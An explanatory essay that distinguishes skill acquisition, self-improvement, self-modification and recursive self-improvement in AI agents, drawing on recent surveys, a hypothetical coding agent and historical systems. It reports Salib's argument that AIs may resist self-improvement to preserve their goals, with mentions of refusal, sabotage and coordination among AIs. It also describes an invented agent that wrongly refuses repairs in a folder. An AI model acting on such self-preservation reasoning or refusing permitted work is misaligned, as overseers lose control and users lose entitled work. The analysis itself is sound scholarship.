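# Skill Acquisition, Self-Improvement and Self-Modification in AI Systems: How to Tell Them Apart

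## What can change in an AI system, and what the words mean

An AI system can keep changing after it is built. It may gain a skill, such as repairing a kind of software fault it previously could not fix. It may improve its own performance on tasks it could already do, or rewrite part of its own design. Researchers, companies and journalists often use "learns", "improves itself" and "evolves" interchangeably for all three changes, although any one can happen without the others.

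Four terms keep them apart here:

- Skill acquisition means gaining a reusable ability to do a kind of task that the system could not do before, or could not do reliably.
- Self-improvement means a retained gain in performance that comes from changes the system itself generated, chose or applied.
- Self-modification means a change that a system makes to its own design (its control code, architecture, learning rule or objective), whether or not it performs better afterwards.
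- Recursive self-improvement means self-improvement in which an earlier change makes the system better at producing later improvements.

Usage in the field has not settled, and most of the researchers who appear below draw at least one of these lines somewhere else.

### The parts of an agent

Most current claims of this kind concern agents. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by observing, acting, taking in the result and acting again. Its core is a foundation model, a large neural network that developers have trained on very broad data. The network's weights are the numbers that training sets. The scaffold, or harness, consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model, which let it carry out a job instead of only answering one question at a time.

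Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write such an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. X stands for the context, the temporary text and internal state that the model works from during one task. Ren and colleagues leave X out of the pair because the agent normally discards it when the task ends.

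For a concrete case, take a coding agent that repairs bugs in a company's software. Nine things about it can change.

| Part | In the coding agent | Place in the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The bug report, the files now open, the plan so far | X, outside the pair |
| Memory | Notes from earlier repairs, and the method for finding them again | In Σ |
| Tools | Code search, editor, test runner | In Σ |
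| Prompts | Standing instructions to the model | In Σ |
| Control code | The loop that calls the model, runs the tests and decides when to stop | In Σ |
| Weights | The numbers inside the neural network | θ |
| Architecture | The number, type and arrangement of the network's layers | Taken for granted |
| Learning rule | The procedure that turns errors into new weights | In the update from one A to the next |
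| Evaluator | The test suite, reward model, judge or person that decides which version is better | In the signal that drives the update |

The agent's actions depend on its weights, scaffold and context. Ren and colleagues write its policy, the rule for picking the next action, as π_θ,Σ(a | X), the probability of action a given context X, with weights θ and scaffold Σ. Changing the scaffold changes the policy even if the weights stay the same, so a rise in an agent's score doesn't prove that the model got better. A few worked examples in the context can also change behaviour sharply, but that change is lost when the context is reset.

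According to Ren and colleagues, lasting changes to an agent's weights take longer and use more computation than lasting changes to its scaffold, and they shift its abilities broadly. Scaffold changes are easier to undo and depend more on the situation.

The items in the last three rows of the table can also change, though in most systems a person chose them once and left them alone. Ren and colleagues trace learnable learning rules back to Bengio and colleagues (1991), who added parameters to the rule that adjusts a network's connections so that an optimiser could tune the rule. Changing architectures go back at least to NEAT, a 2002 method that grows a network's wiring and keeps the variants that perform well.

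### What counts as learning

The usual definition of learning, from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), is improving with experience at some task. It involves a task T, a performance measure P and a body of experience E. Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* gives the fuller wording, in which a program learns from E, with respect to T and P, when its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E.

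Most of the work in applying the definition is specifying T, P and E. For the coding agent, T might be repairing bugs in Python programs, P the share of repairs that pass a hidden set of tests, and E a thousand earlier repairs with their outcomes. If P were instead the time each repair takes, the same agent may have learned nothing over the same month, or may have got worse.

*Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an encyclopedia article from two decades earlier, defines a learning system more loosely, as any system that uses information from one interaction with its environment to perform better in later ones. Its examples include database systems, which alter stored assertions; adaptive controllers, which alter parameters; and concept-formation programs, which alter structures. Systems in which people do part of the work also qualify, so a customer database learns when a clerk corrects an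 address.

Mitchell's definition does not obviously exclude the database. If T is questions about addresses, P is the share of correct answers and E is the clerk's corrections, the database counts as learning. The advantage of Mitchell's definition is that a speaker has to name the task and the measure, so a listener can see how modest the claim is.

Both definitions make improvement part of learning, but others do not. The lecture slides for the University of Minnesota Duluth's *Intro to Machine Learning* list several short ones. Herbert Simon's (1983) requires that the system do the same task, or similar ones, more effectively next time. Marvin Minsky's (1985) requires useful changes in the mind. One that the slides attribute to John McCarthy, with the year 1968, requires only new or altered representations of experience.

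Learning here means a change in a system, caused by experience, that affects how it performs later, for better or worse. Suppose the coding agent stores a mistaken note that nobody may touch the payments folder, and from then on refuses to make any repairs there. This counts as learning because experience changed how the agent works, even though it became less useful. A definition that required improvement would exclude this case.

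When "learned" is used in the wider sense, readers can conclude very little from "it learned" alone. For example, they can't tell how long the change lasts. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the boundary across which they measure persistence. A robot that adjusts its grip between two attempts at the same cup has kept a change across a much weaker boundary than one that still grips better after a full reset, or in another building.

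A skill is narrower than learning, and the literature also uses the word in a second sense. In this report, a skill is an ability. Ren and colleagues define it instead as a named update that the agent makes to itself, keeps and reuses. The agent can store the update as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, a piece of control logic or a change in the weights, so calling it a skill doesn't specify which part changed. Under this report's definition, an agent that can repair a new kind of bug after engineers train it has acquired a skill, even though it didn't make the change itself. Adding forty routines to an agent's skill library doesn't count as acquiring skills if the routines don't work.

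### Learner and improver

Some skills act on the world and some act on the agent. Ren and colleagues contrast a learned routine for collecting wood with a routine for writing new tools or patching the agent's own scaffold. The same division runs through whole systems. The learner is the part that does the task and that learning changes. The improver is the procedure that chooses experience, builds feedback, and proposes and accepts changes to the learner. Han and colleagues express the relation in two equations:

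x(t+1) = U_φ(x(t), D(t))

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

The letter t counts rounds of improvement. x(t) is the learner in round t, made up of its policy, predictive models and stored skills. D(t) is the experience available in that round, and φ (phi) is the improver. U is the update that turns the current learner and the experience into the next learner. The φ attached to U means that the current improver governs the update. R is the revision that turns the current improver into the next one.

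Han and colleagues illustrate this with a robot learning to grasp. The first equation covers the case where the robot fails to grasp several objects, and training on those failures adjusts its grasping policy so that it grasps better. The second applies when the system also detects that its data contain too few cases of objects slipping, changes how it samples experience, and keeps the new sampling method for later training.

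In ordinary machine learning, the second equation leaves the improver unchanged, so φ(t+1) = φ(t), and the same training procedure runs every round however much the learner changes. A recursive connection appears only when the first equation uses the revised improver φ(t+1) to produce x(t+2).

The equations don't guarantee that x(t+1) performs better than x(t), or that the new improver is better than the old one. Han and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence on each point. A higher success rate is evidence that the robot grasps better. A new sampling method that persists into later training is evidence that the process changed. To show that the new method is better than the old one, a researcher has to train two copies of the same starting policy with the same resources, one with each method, and compare the resulting policies.

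The equations also don't specify who performs R, so it could be a human engineer. Han and colleagues restrict the word "recursive" to revisions that the system generates, but they state that restriction in prose, not in the equations.

According to Han and colleagues, whether part of a system belongs to the learner or the improver depends on how it is used. A world model, which predicts what will follow from an action, belongs to the learner when the robot plans with it and to the improver when it generates practice data for training. Weights can also belong to either. In RL², a method from research on learning to learn, training stores a fast learning procedure in a recurrent network's weights, and the network then adapts within a single trial by changing its internal state. In MAML, another such method, training finds good starting weights, and the rule for adapting them stays fixed.

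This division differs from the one between design and everything else. If the coding agent rewrites its code for opening files, it has modified its design but not its improver. If it saves a note in memory about which failures to practise on next, and a fixed training script follows the note, the agent has revised its improver without changing any code.

### Yampolskiy's three levels

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies self-improving software into three levels by how much self-modification it involves.

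1. Modification. The software alters its own code without any gain in performance. The typical purpose is disguise: a virus rewrites its code so that detection software fails to recognise it, or a company's program scrambles itself against reverse engineering. The underlying algorithm stays as it was.
2. Improvement, which he also calls weak self-improvement. The software tunes itself to its users or surroundings. A genetic algorithm, for instance, breeds and selects better settings against a fixed measure of fitness. Early gains come easily, later ones shrink, and the basic algorithm is unlikely to turn into a fundamentally more capable one.
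3. Recursive improvement, or strong self-improvement. The software "gets better at getting better". It can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so several times, with each version better than the original at optimising its successors. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind.

This report's definitions differ from his in three ways. The first concerns modification, which he defines to exclude improvement. Here the word describes what changed, whether or not the result is better. The difference matters when an agent rewrites its control loop to perform better but ends up performing worse. That change fits none of his levels, because it alters the algorithm rather than disguising it, but doesn't improve it. Conversely, a virus that only scrambles its appearance hardly modifies its design in the sense used here.

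Yampolskiy also ranks the three levels by how much a system has modified itself. But the size of a change to a system's design need not match the gain in performance. Performance may improve a lot after a small edit to a memory file and not at all after a complete rewrite.

He also sets a much higher bar for recursion, requiring the capacity for repeated, wholesale replacement, and reports the theory that such a system would escape diminishing returns. This report requires only one change that makes the system better at producing later improvements, even if the process stalls soon afterwards. Han and colleagues set a lower bar still. For what they call mechanistic recursive self-improvement, the system only has to make a revised process, keep it and use it again, and whether the revision helps is tested separately. So "recursive self-improvement" can mean that a system revised its way of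 learning, that the revision helped, or that the system can go on making such revisions without limit. Readers should find out which of these the speaker means before looking at any evidence.

Yampolskiy's example of a process that stalls is a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The compiler has improved itself, but it is less clear whether it has done so recursively, because a faster compiler that finds the same optimisations as before is no better at finding them. Similarly, in his view, a system that buys more memory has not become better at improving itself, but one that invents a faster kind of memory might have.

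### One coding agent, three separate changes

The coding agent shows most clearly that these notions are independent. The following cases are invented, and their figures serve only to make them concrete.

Suppose the agent cannot repair race conditions, which are faults that appear only when two parts of a program run at the same time and their steps happen in an unlucky order. Its engineers collect several thousand solved examples and retrain the model on them. Afterwards the agent repairs most new race conditions it encounters. It has acquired a skill and learned in Mitchell's sense. But it did not improve itself or modify its design, because people chose the examples, ran the training and approved the result.

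Suppose instead that the agent's weights and code stay fixed. Each night the agent reviews the day's repairs, all of a kind it already handles reliably, and writes short notes on where it lost time. A fixed script keeps a note only if the agent works faster with it on a separate set of bugs. After a month the agent needs four test runs per repair instead of seven. This is self-improvement because the agent generated the changes, they lasted, and performance rose. The agent has no new skill, since it can do nothing it could not do before, and its control code, architecture, learning rule and objective are unchanged.

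In the last case, the agent modifies itself without improving at anything. It has permission to edit its own control code, and it adds a step in which the model summarises every file before working on it. From then on it works from the summaries, which leave out details that matter. Successful repairs fall from 80 in 100 to 65, and each one costs more.

The usual evidence would not distinguish these cases well. A benchmark would show a gain after the retraining, and also after the month of note-taking if it counted test runs, but the record of code changes would be empty in both cases. After the agent's own edit, that record would show a real change in design, but not that the change was a mistake.

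The three notions can also overlap. If the agent wrote itself a debugging tool, changed its control loop to call the tool, and could then repair race conditions for the first time, the same event would count as a new skill, as self-improvement and as self-modification. Such cases probably explain much of the loose use of these terms, since a person who has seen all three occur together has little reason to name them separately.

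### How the words came to overlap

The mathematician Alan Turing had already made most of these distinctions. Turing (1950) proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. This splits the work between the child program and its education. The improver is a person, the experimenter, who teaches one child machine, sees how well it learns, tries another, and keeps the better design. Turing compared this procedure with natural selection.

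Turing saw that a learning machine might seem contradictory, because rules that completely describe how a machine will react, whatever happens to it, should never change. He answered that the machine's rules of operation do stay the same, and that learning changes lesser rules that hold only temporarily. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In the notation above, learning changes x while φ stays fixed.

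Turing went further in another passage, where he suggested that some of the machine's instructions might govern the order in which it applies its methods, such as a rule to avoid a method once another has proved quicker. He allowed that the machine might arrive at some of these instructions by itself. Such an instruction comes close to a revised improver. Turing discussed all of this under the single heading "learning machines".

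The best-known early program of the kind played checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to beat the person who wrote its program after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program scored a board position by multiplying numerical features of the board by coefficients and adding the results. In one experiment it acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its coefficients after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. If Alpha lost three times, the program usually made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring to get it out of a dead end.

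The program could also change which terms it used, working with 16 at a time from a list of 38. When a term repeatedly proved the weakest, the program replaced it with one from the reserve. But Samuel wrote the list, and he admitted that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way for the program to invent new terms. He did not let the program change one further term, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the task. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to play better give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Samuel could also intervene manually when the learning went wrong.

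By the definition used here, this program improved itself, because it generated and applied the changes that made it play better, though it could not change its own design. Ren and colleagues, however, class Turing's and Samuel's systems as advanced learning systems because the architectures and learning algorithms stayed fixed, and they reserve true self-improvement for systems that rewrite their own logic. Yet their formal definition, which covers agents built on foundation models, includes an agent that only produces experience for an outside training procedure to use. The survey therefore uses "self-improvement" in two senses.

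*Models of Learning Systems* interprets the checkers program differently again, using a version that learned from experts' recorded moves. It describes the program as a system with two layers, in which the lower layer adjusts coefficients and the upper layer changes the features available to the lower one. Samuel, the designer, is above both as the final critic. Swapping features revises the framework in which the lower layer learns, but at Samuel's level the swap is a fixed procedure choosing from his list.

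By 1978 the vocabulary had spread across several fields. The same article lists adaptation, learning, concept formation, induction, self-organisation and self-repair as terms with a variety of meanings, and warns that problems under different names may be identical. Some of the meanings would mislead a reader now. In one set of engineering definitions from 1975, a "self-organizing" system was an adaptive or learning system whose initial state was unknown, random or unimportant. The prefix did not imply that the system redesigned itself. That idea came separately, from speculation about machines that design better machines, such as I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1966.

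Foundation models brought these strands together, because one agent can now redraft an answer, write notes, generate training data and edit its own code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found many terms (self-refine, self-correct, self-reward, self-play, self-distill, self-evolve and others) applied to work with very different ambitions. They sorted the papers by what the system improves: 393 concern its behaviour during use, 340 its training, 318 its evaluator and 139 the conduct of AI research, with 60 more on theory, limits and safety. They also classified the papers by how far people still check the changes. Nearly all of the papers concern improvement against a fixed, external evaluator.

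Authors posted 74 per cent of the papers in 2026, which helps to explain why usage has not settled, although the searches favoured recent work and so the figure somewhat overstates the recent growth. The categories are also rough, because Chen and colleagues assigned papers mostly by keyword rules and one person made the corrections. They estimate that about 54 of the 379 papers from their second round of searching are off topic. The counts are little more than a guide to where researchers are busy.

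Their own definition of self-improvement is wider than most. A system qualifies if it helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Under this definition, a chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a date has improved itself. It has not under the definition Ren and colleagues use, or the one used here, because no change to the system remains once the conversation ends.

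Most of the "self-" words are clearer when tied to a part of the system. Self-refinement, in its basic form, changes a draft in the context and leaves the weights alone. In self-play, the model supplies its own tasks or opponents, so the system generates the experience D, and the lasting change is in the weights. Self-rewarding training uses the model's own judgments as the reward, so the evaluator is part of the system. "Self-evolving" is harder to tie to one part. Chen and colleagues use "deployment-time self-evolution" for a redrafted answer, which is gone when the episode ends; a weight update during use, which may last a session; and an edit to the harness, which can last indefinitely.

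## Who made the change, and what counts as the system itself

Self-improvement and self-modification both require that a change come from the system itself, so using either term requires defining the system boundary, which separates the system from everything outside it. If engineers retrain a neural network, the network has not modified itself. But if the system includes both the network and a training program that decides when to run, then the system has modified itself when that program retrains the network.

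Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, defines self-modification as a transformation of a system's organisation that the system's own functioning at least partly produces, and requires anyone who claims it to state which system they mean. Koch adds that widening the system's boundary only changes the object under study. It does not show that the smaller system inside did more than before. A company therefore can't conclude that its model improves itself just because its research pipeline does.

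### One event under four boundaries

Suppose engineers ask a coding model, M1, to write a better training program. They test the program and use it to train a second model, M2, on new data. M2 solves more programming problems than M1, so the engineers replace M1 with M2 in an existing agent, keeping the agent's memory and tools. Whether this is self-improvement depends on what counts as the system.

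| Boundary | What changed inside it | Who made the change | Self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, M1 | Nothing | Nobody | No. M1 helped to build another system |
| The agent with its scaffold | The weights, when M2 replaced M1 | The agent wrote the program; engineers did the rest | Partly |
| The line of successive models | Its newest member is better | M1 wrote the program; engineers did the rest | Partly |
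| The company with its staff | Its models and its agent | The company | Yes, but trivially |

The verdicts for the agent and for the line of models are "partly" because M1 generated the change, but engineers chose and applied it. The two differ in what makes each a single system. The agent is a running system that keeps its notes and tools through the swap, while the models in the line may share only a maker and a product name.

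The company's "yes" is trivial and gives no information about AI, because the company would also have improved its own models if its staff had written every line by hand and M1 had written nothing.

Real claims are seldom this explicit. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company said helped to engineer itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes a passage from the announcement in which OpenAI credits company-wide research projects that ran for months or years and that Codex was speeding up. In the same passage, OpenAI praises the abilities of early versions of the new model. "Itself" is accurate only if an early version and the finished one count as the same system, and "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work the staff did.

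A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes two meanings of the term, which draw the boundary of the system differently. In "easy" recursive self-improvement, AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI. This counts as self-improvement if the system is the line of models. In the "hard" kind, an AI changes itself by some means other than changing the values of its weights, and the new version keeps exactly the same memories and goals but uses computing power or data better. M1's training program is a small contribution to the easy kind and has nothing to do with the hard kind.

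### Assigning credit

Once the system's boundary is fixed, credit for a change depends on who set the goal, who proposed the change, who judged it and who put it into effect. For M2, the engineers set the goal, M1 proposed the change, and the engineers judged it and put it into effect. If a program judged the change, credit also depends on who wrote that program.

*SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves both its scaffold and its weights "without further human intervention", given only a task specification and a verifier, the component that checks results. The system proposes and makes the changes, but its goal and the standard for judging results come from outside. The quoted phrase accurately describes what happens after the start, but a reader who misses the word "further" will also credit the system with setting the goal and the standard.

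*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, turns part of this procedure into rules for classifying studies. A study counts as "self" only if what changed includes the system running the loop (its weights, harness, memory or improver). An agent that tunes a customer's database overnight does not qualify, because the database is separate from the agent. In much of the scaffold research that *SIA* summarises, a "meta-agent" rewrites the prompts and code of an agent that does the task. If the meta-agent itself never changes, the study does not count as "self" under this rule.

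The audit separately records what ranks or accepts the changes: the results of running them, reference answers, people, a separate judge or reward model, or the acting system's own judgment. One study may use several of these.

Chen and colleagues grade human involvement by who validates a change:

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change.
- With a human on the loop, the signal is automatic (a test run, a reward model, a proof checker), but people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.
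- In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

Most of the work Chen and colleagues survey has a human on the loop. Their scale covers judging a change and part of putting it into effect, but they say it takes the objective as given, so it does not record who set the goal. A higher grade of autonomy also does not mean a better system. Language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse, so most newer systems tie self-criticism to an external check. Chen and colleagues call this a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

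Ren and colleagues divide the work differently. They split each round of self-improvement into two phases:

A(t+1) = U(A(1…t), E(π, Σ(t), C(t)))

The agent carries out E by running its policy π, with its scaffold Σ, on a set of tasks C. This yields a signal, such as a record of attempts, a critique or a proposed edit. U then applies that signal to the agent's history of configurations to produce the next one. The agent has to perform E, but U may be someone else's training procedure. Their definition therefore includes an agent that only generates practice data. They say that such an agent induces its improvement indirectly, whereas one that edits its own prompts implements it directly and carries out far more of the improvement process itself.

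Yampolskiy also uses the words "direct" and "indirect", but with a stricter test. Improvement is direct if the system itself is responsible for all the modifications, and indirect if an AI and human scientists, or several AI systems, produce it together. This distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary, since a group of cooperating AI systems becomes a direct self-improver if one treats the whole group as a single system. In 2015, Yampolskiy already saw a limited form of the human-AI team in scientists who used steadily better software to build better AI. He would not call this self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stayed the same. This demanding standard requires every important part of the improver to improve.

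The human role in judging a system's changes can be easy to miss. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could generate, modify and test its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### The "self" in company claims

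Company statements can change what counts as the system from one sentence to the next. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, quotes an Anthropic statement about "compute multipliers", which are methods that get the same model from less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of computing power needs 25. Anthropic first refers to multipliers that "we discover", then predicts that its model, Claude, will discover them "entirely by itself", so the discoverer changes from the company to the model. Even a model that discovers a multiplier alone has only proposed a change, unless it also tests the method and decides to train with it.

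Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is in claims of self-improvement. He criticises Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes, and an assessment of how much AI has sped up the company's progress. Anthropic commissioned the assessment from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

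Salvaggio argues that a loop of improvement needs something to generate a signal and something to change that signal when it stops being useful. Developers have trained recent models heavily on tasks with automatically checkable answers, especially code and mathematics. He accepts that the resulting gains are real but denies that they show an ability to choose problems or redirect a search. He compares a closed loop without that ability to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

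His evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026). AI agents worked on research questions from papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet published, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they did not use feedback well or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio calls this a spectacular failure, but the experiment consisted of two case studies, so it is weak evidence for a general limit.

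The criticism weakens the case for the word "self" more than the claim of faster progress. A company whose model writes most of its code may well progress faster, and METR's estimate could be right about the company. But the estimate would still be little evidence of who chose the research problems or decided which results to trust.

### Program and content

A second line within the system separates its program from the content the program works on. In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, Goertzel tried to distinguish self-programming from learning and found that he could not do so crisply. Informally, self-programming changes the basic code that guides a system's thinking, while learning changes the knowledge that the code uses. He treats learning as a change that raises intelligence, so for a fair comparison he considers only self-programming that also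 raises it.

He then imagines two systems. System A is little more than an operating system on which various agents can run and adapt to one another. System B has ten cognitive processes built into its architecture. Suppose A is running ten agents that closely match B's ten processes, and both systems make the same improvement, B to one of its processes and A to the matching agent. The change counts as self-programming in B, because the process belongs to the infrastructure, but only as learning in A, because the agents are content.

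The problem arises within a single system in OpenCog, an AI framework that Goertzel worked on. Its developers could write its inference process in C++ or as a small program in OpenCog's own internal language. The system could not yet rewrite its C++ code, but Goertzel imagines it reading that code, altering it and recompiling itself. He says this would "not really" be fundamentally different from altering the internal program.

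One way out is to let each architecture define its own line. Goertzel finds that unsatisfying, because the word would then have no meaning that carried over from one architecture to another. He proposes a matter of degree instead:

self-programming(x; T) = amount of learning about x during T × intelligence-criticality of x during T

The system has learned about a feature x over a period T to the extent that x changed during T in a way that goes with a rise in intelligence. A feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in intelligence. An inference rule scores high on this measure no matter where the system stores it, while the colour of a menu scores close to zero.

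The formula makes systems A and B comparable, but it could score a stored fact on which everything else relies as high as control code. The coding agent that damaged itself with a summarising step would score zero because the change came with no gain in intelligence, so the formula can't help identify a failed redesign. It also requires a number for general intelligence, which Goertzel can define mathematically but does not offer as a practical test. He ended his paper ambivalent about whether self-programming was an important notion.

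His two systems show that what counts as "program" and what counts as "content" depends on how the system is described. That doesn't make the distinction empty, because once the description is fixed, there are facts about what changed and what stayed in place underneath. If a bad edit breaks one of A's agents, the operating system below it is intact and could reload an old copy. If B has no such layer, the same edit may disable the machinery needed to repair the damage.

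Koch suggests a less arbitrary way to describe a system, based on what each part does. Some parts constrain how the system operates, some can change those parts, and some select among changes. Koch builds a fuller classification on this idea. The C++ version and the internal version of OpenCog's inference process belong to the same class because they do the same job. By that standard, rewriting either one is self-modification, and so is the change to A's agents, regardless of what their designer calls them.

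### Blind and reflexive change

Koch calls a change blind if a system changes itself without representing what it is changing. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, is an example if the optimiser that carries it out counts as part of the system. A change is reflexive if the system represents the part being changed, or the process that changes it, and this representation plays a causal role in choosing or carrying out the change. For example, someone changes reflexively when they notice that they always answer the easy emails first and resolve to stop.

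Koch distinguishes between what a system can represent about itself, what it can change from within, and what a designer can inspect and edit. The last is the easiest to confuse with the other two. An engineer can read and alter every weight in a model, while the model itself has no access to them. Conversely, a person with a complete map of their own brain could not use it to adjust a single synapse.

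Whether a change is reflexive does not depend on how deep it goes. A blind search could replace a system's learning rule, and a system could describe itself in detail without that description affecting anything. The requirement that a self-description have a causal effect comes from Pattie Maes, who in 1987 made it a condition for programs that reason about themselves. Human self-reports show why it is needed. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), people gave reasons for choices they had not made.

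An AI agent can therefore explain its own edit fluently even if the explanation did not produce the edit. Koch asks researchers to measure separately what the system represents, what it can change, and whether the first influences the second. To test the coding agent, researchers could give it a false description of its control loop and check whether its next edits fit the description or the real loop.

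Koch also offers a hypothesis about how people and machines differ. People can describe their goals and strategies fairly well but have little access to the neural processes underneath. Designers can often access the code and weights of current AI systems, but nobody has established that the systems themselves have comparable access. The paper reports no experiments, so this remains a conjecture, and Koch limits it to what current evidence allows.

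### The same system improved, or a different one

Yampolskiy noted that if repeated improvement changes most of a system's source code from one generation to the next, it is unclear what "self" refers to. He suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement" to avoid this philosophical problem. On this reading, a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, rather than to improve itself.

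The new name fits badly where the changes are in the weights, as they are in most current systems. The phrase "the same goals" also brings back the question of continuity, because someone still has to decide whether the old and new goals match. Yampolskiy himself asked whether some code, such as the encoded goals or the module that verifies changes, must stay fixed from generation to generation, like the stretches of DNA that related species share almost unchanged.

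Philosophers call this the problem of diachronic identity, or identity over time. In a brief discussion, Koch says that if a system changes only its local rules, the mechanisms and criteria that stay stable can make it the same system. If those can change too, they no longer settle the question, and Koch leaves open which features two successive versions must share to count as one system.

The candidates give different results in ordinary cases. When engineers replace M1 with M2 in an agent, all the weights may be new while the notes, tools and instructions stay the same. The agent is a replacement if judged by its weights, but it is the old agent with better abilities if judged by memory and goals, the test in the forum post's "hard" kind of improvement. Requiring the same goals looks too strict as a general test, since people remain themselves through large changes in what they want. Koch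 cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who in 2014 described experiences that people choose knowing that their preferences will change in ways they can hardly predict.

Chen and colleagues encounter a practical version of the same problem. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research method appears in three separate cells of their classification, which doesn't show that the three improvements were parts of one development. They know of no measurement in the literature that would capture this.

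Most performance claims don't depend on whether M1 and M2 are the same system. M2 solves more problems than M1 either way, and a developer can list what carried over from one to the other. Identity matters when we ask whether a system has reason to want the change.

### Whether an AI would build a better successor

People usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says such AIs probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever one wants.

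Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an improved AI threatens its unimproved original in the same way that a smarter-than-human AI threatens people. His talk of AIs that "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphor, because his argument requires only that they act as if they had such states.

The standard argument that AI is dangerous to humans has three premises. Any level of ability can go with any goal. Almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. And it is hard to align a capable system, that is, to make it pursue the goals its maker intends. None of these premises depends on the maker being human, so Salib applies them to an AI that is considering building a more capable version of itself.

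He gives an example in which AI1 makes paper clips and builds a stronger system, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a different goal, such as collecting steel, AI2 may dismantle AI1 for its metal. If AI1 copies its own goal into AI2, and that goal counts only the clips a system makes itself, AI2 becomes a rival for resources. AI1 could instead give both systems one shared objective, or rewrite its own code. But the goals a system picks up in training can differ from the objective its designers trained it on. AI1 may have come to value collecting steel, for example, while a better optimiser of the shared objective might find that aluminium clips are cheaper and stop collecting steel.

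Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that modifying itself is no safer for an AI than building a successor, because in either case the new version may not share the old one's goals and would then have no reason to change back. His argument holds even if the two versions count as a single system, because counting them that way does not give them the same goals.

According to Salib, whether an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could improve itself before it could recognise the risk would go ahead, while one that recognised the risk but could not yet solve alignment would hold back. Salib thinks the safer orders are more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the risk but has not been enough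 to solve alignment. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at about human level, at least if the decision were up to AIs. He adds that AIs may be better than people at agreeing not to race one another.

Critics have replied that many improvements, such as faster processors, more memory or a good search tool, would make a system more capable without putting its goals at risk. They add that an AI could proceed in small steps, with checks and backups. Salib grants that some changes are safer but doubts that they would transform a system's abilities. His point about changing back also applies to backups, which help only if something other than the altered system decides when to restore them. How much safe improvement is available is an empirical question, and neither side has evidence from systems of the kind they describe.

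Both sides also infer behaviour from goals in general. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) urge caution about a related inference, from capability to power-seeking. They write that whether a system comes to value resources or continued operation, or becomes reluctant to be replaced, depends on the particular system and its constraints.

Another reply is that the choice may not belong to the AI. If a model can improve AI systems, its developers will probably have it do so, whatever it prefers. Salib's argument covers cases where the AI sets the goal or can effectively refuse. In the example of M1 and M2, engineers asked for the training program, tested it and ran it. M1's preferences, if it had any, would have mattered only if it had refused or sabotaged the work.

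## Testing whether a system has acquired a skill

Identifying who changed a system doesn't establish that it can now do something it couldn't do before. A coding agent may score higher after a month of practice because it has a new ability, but a single score isn't enough to rule out other causes. Useful information may still be in the agent's context, it may get more attempts at each task, practice may have made an existing ability easier to elicit, or engineers may have given it a better scaffold.

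### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A program can play chess at master level but be unable to learn draughts. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats skill as the product of a process and calls the process "intelligence". A learning system practises a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of what it can do at that task. An examiner then runs this copy on new situations, without the learning system, and the copy's average score is the skill. For a computer game, the learning system would be the training algorithm, and the skill program would be the network it produces.

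Chollet separates the two because developers can buy skill. With enough built-in knowledge or practice data, they can reach a high score on a given task without making the system any better at learning. His measure corrects for this by dividing by what went in. In simplified form:

efficiency = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Skill here is the score the evaluator requires on a task, weighted by how much the task matters to the evaluator. The other three terms compare the lengths of computer programs.

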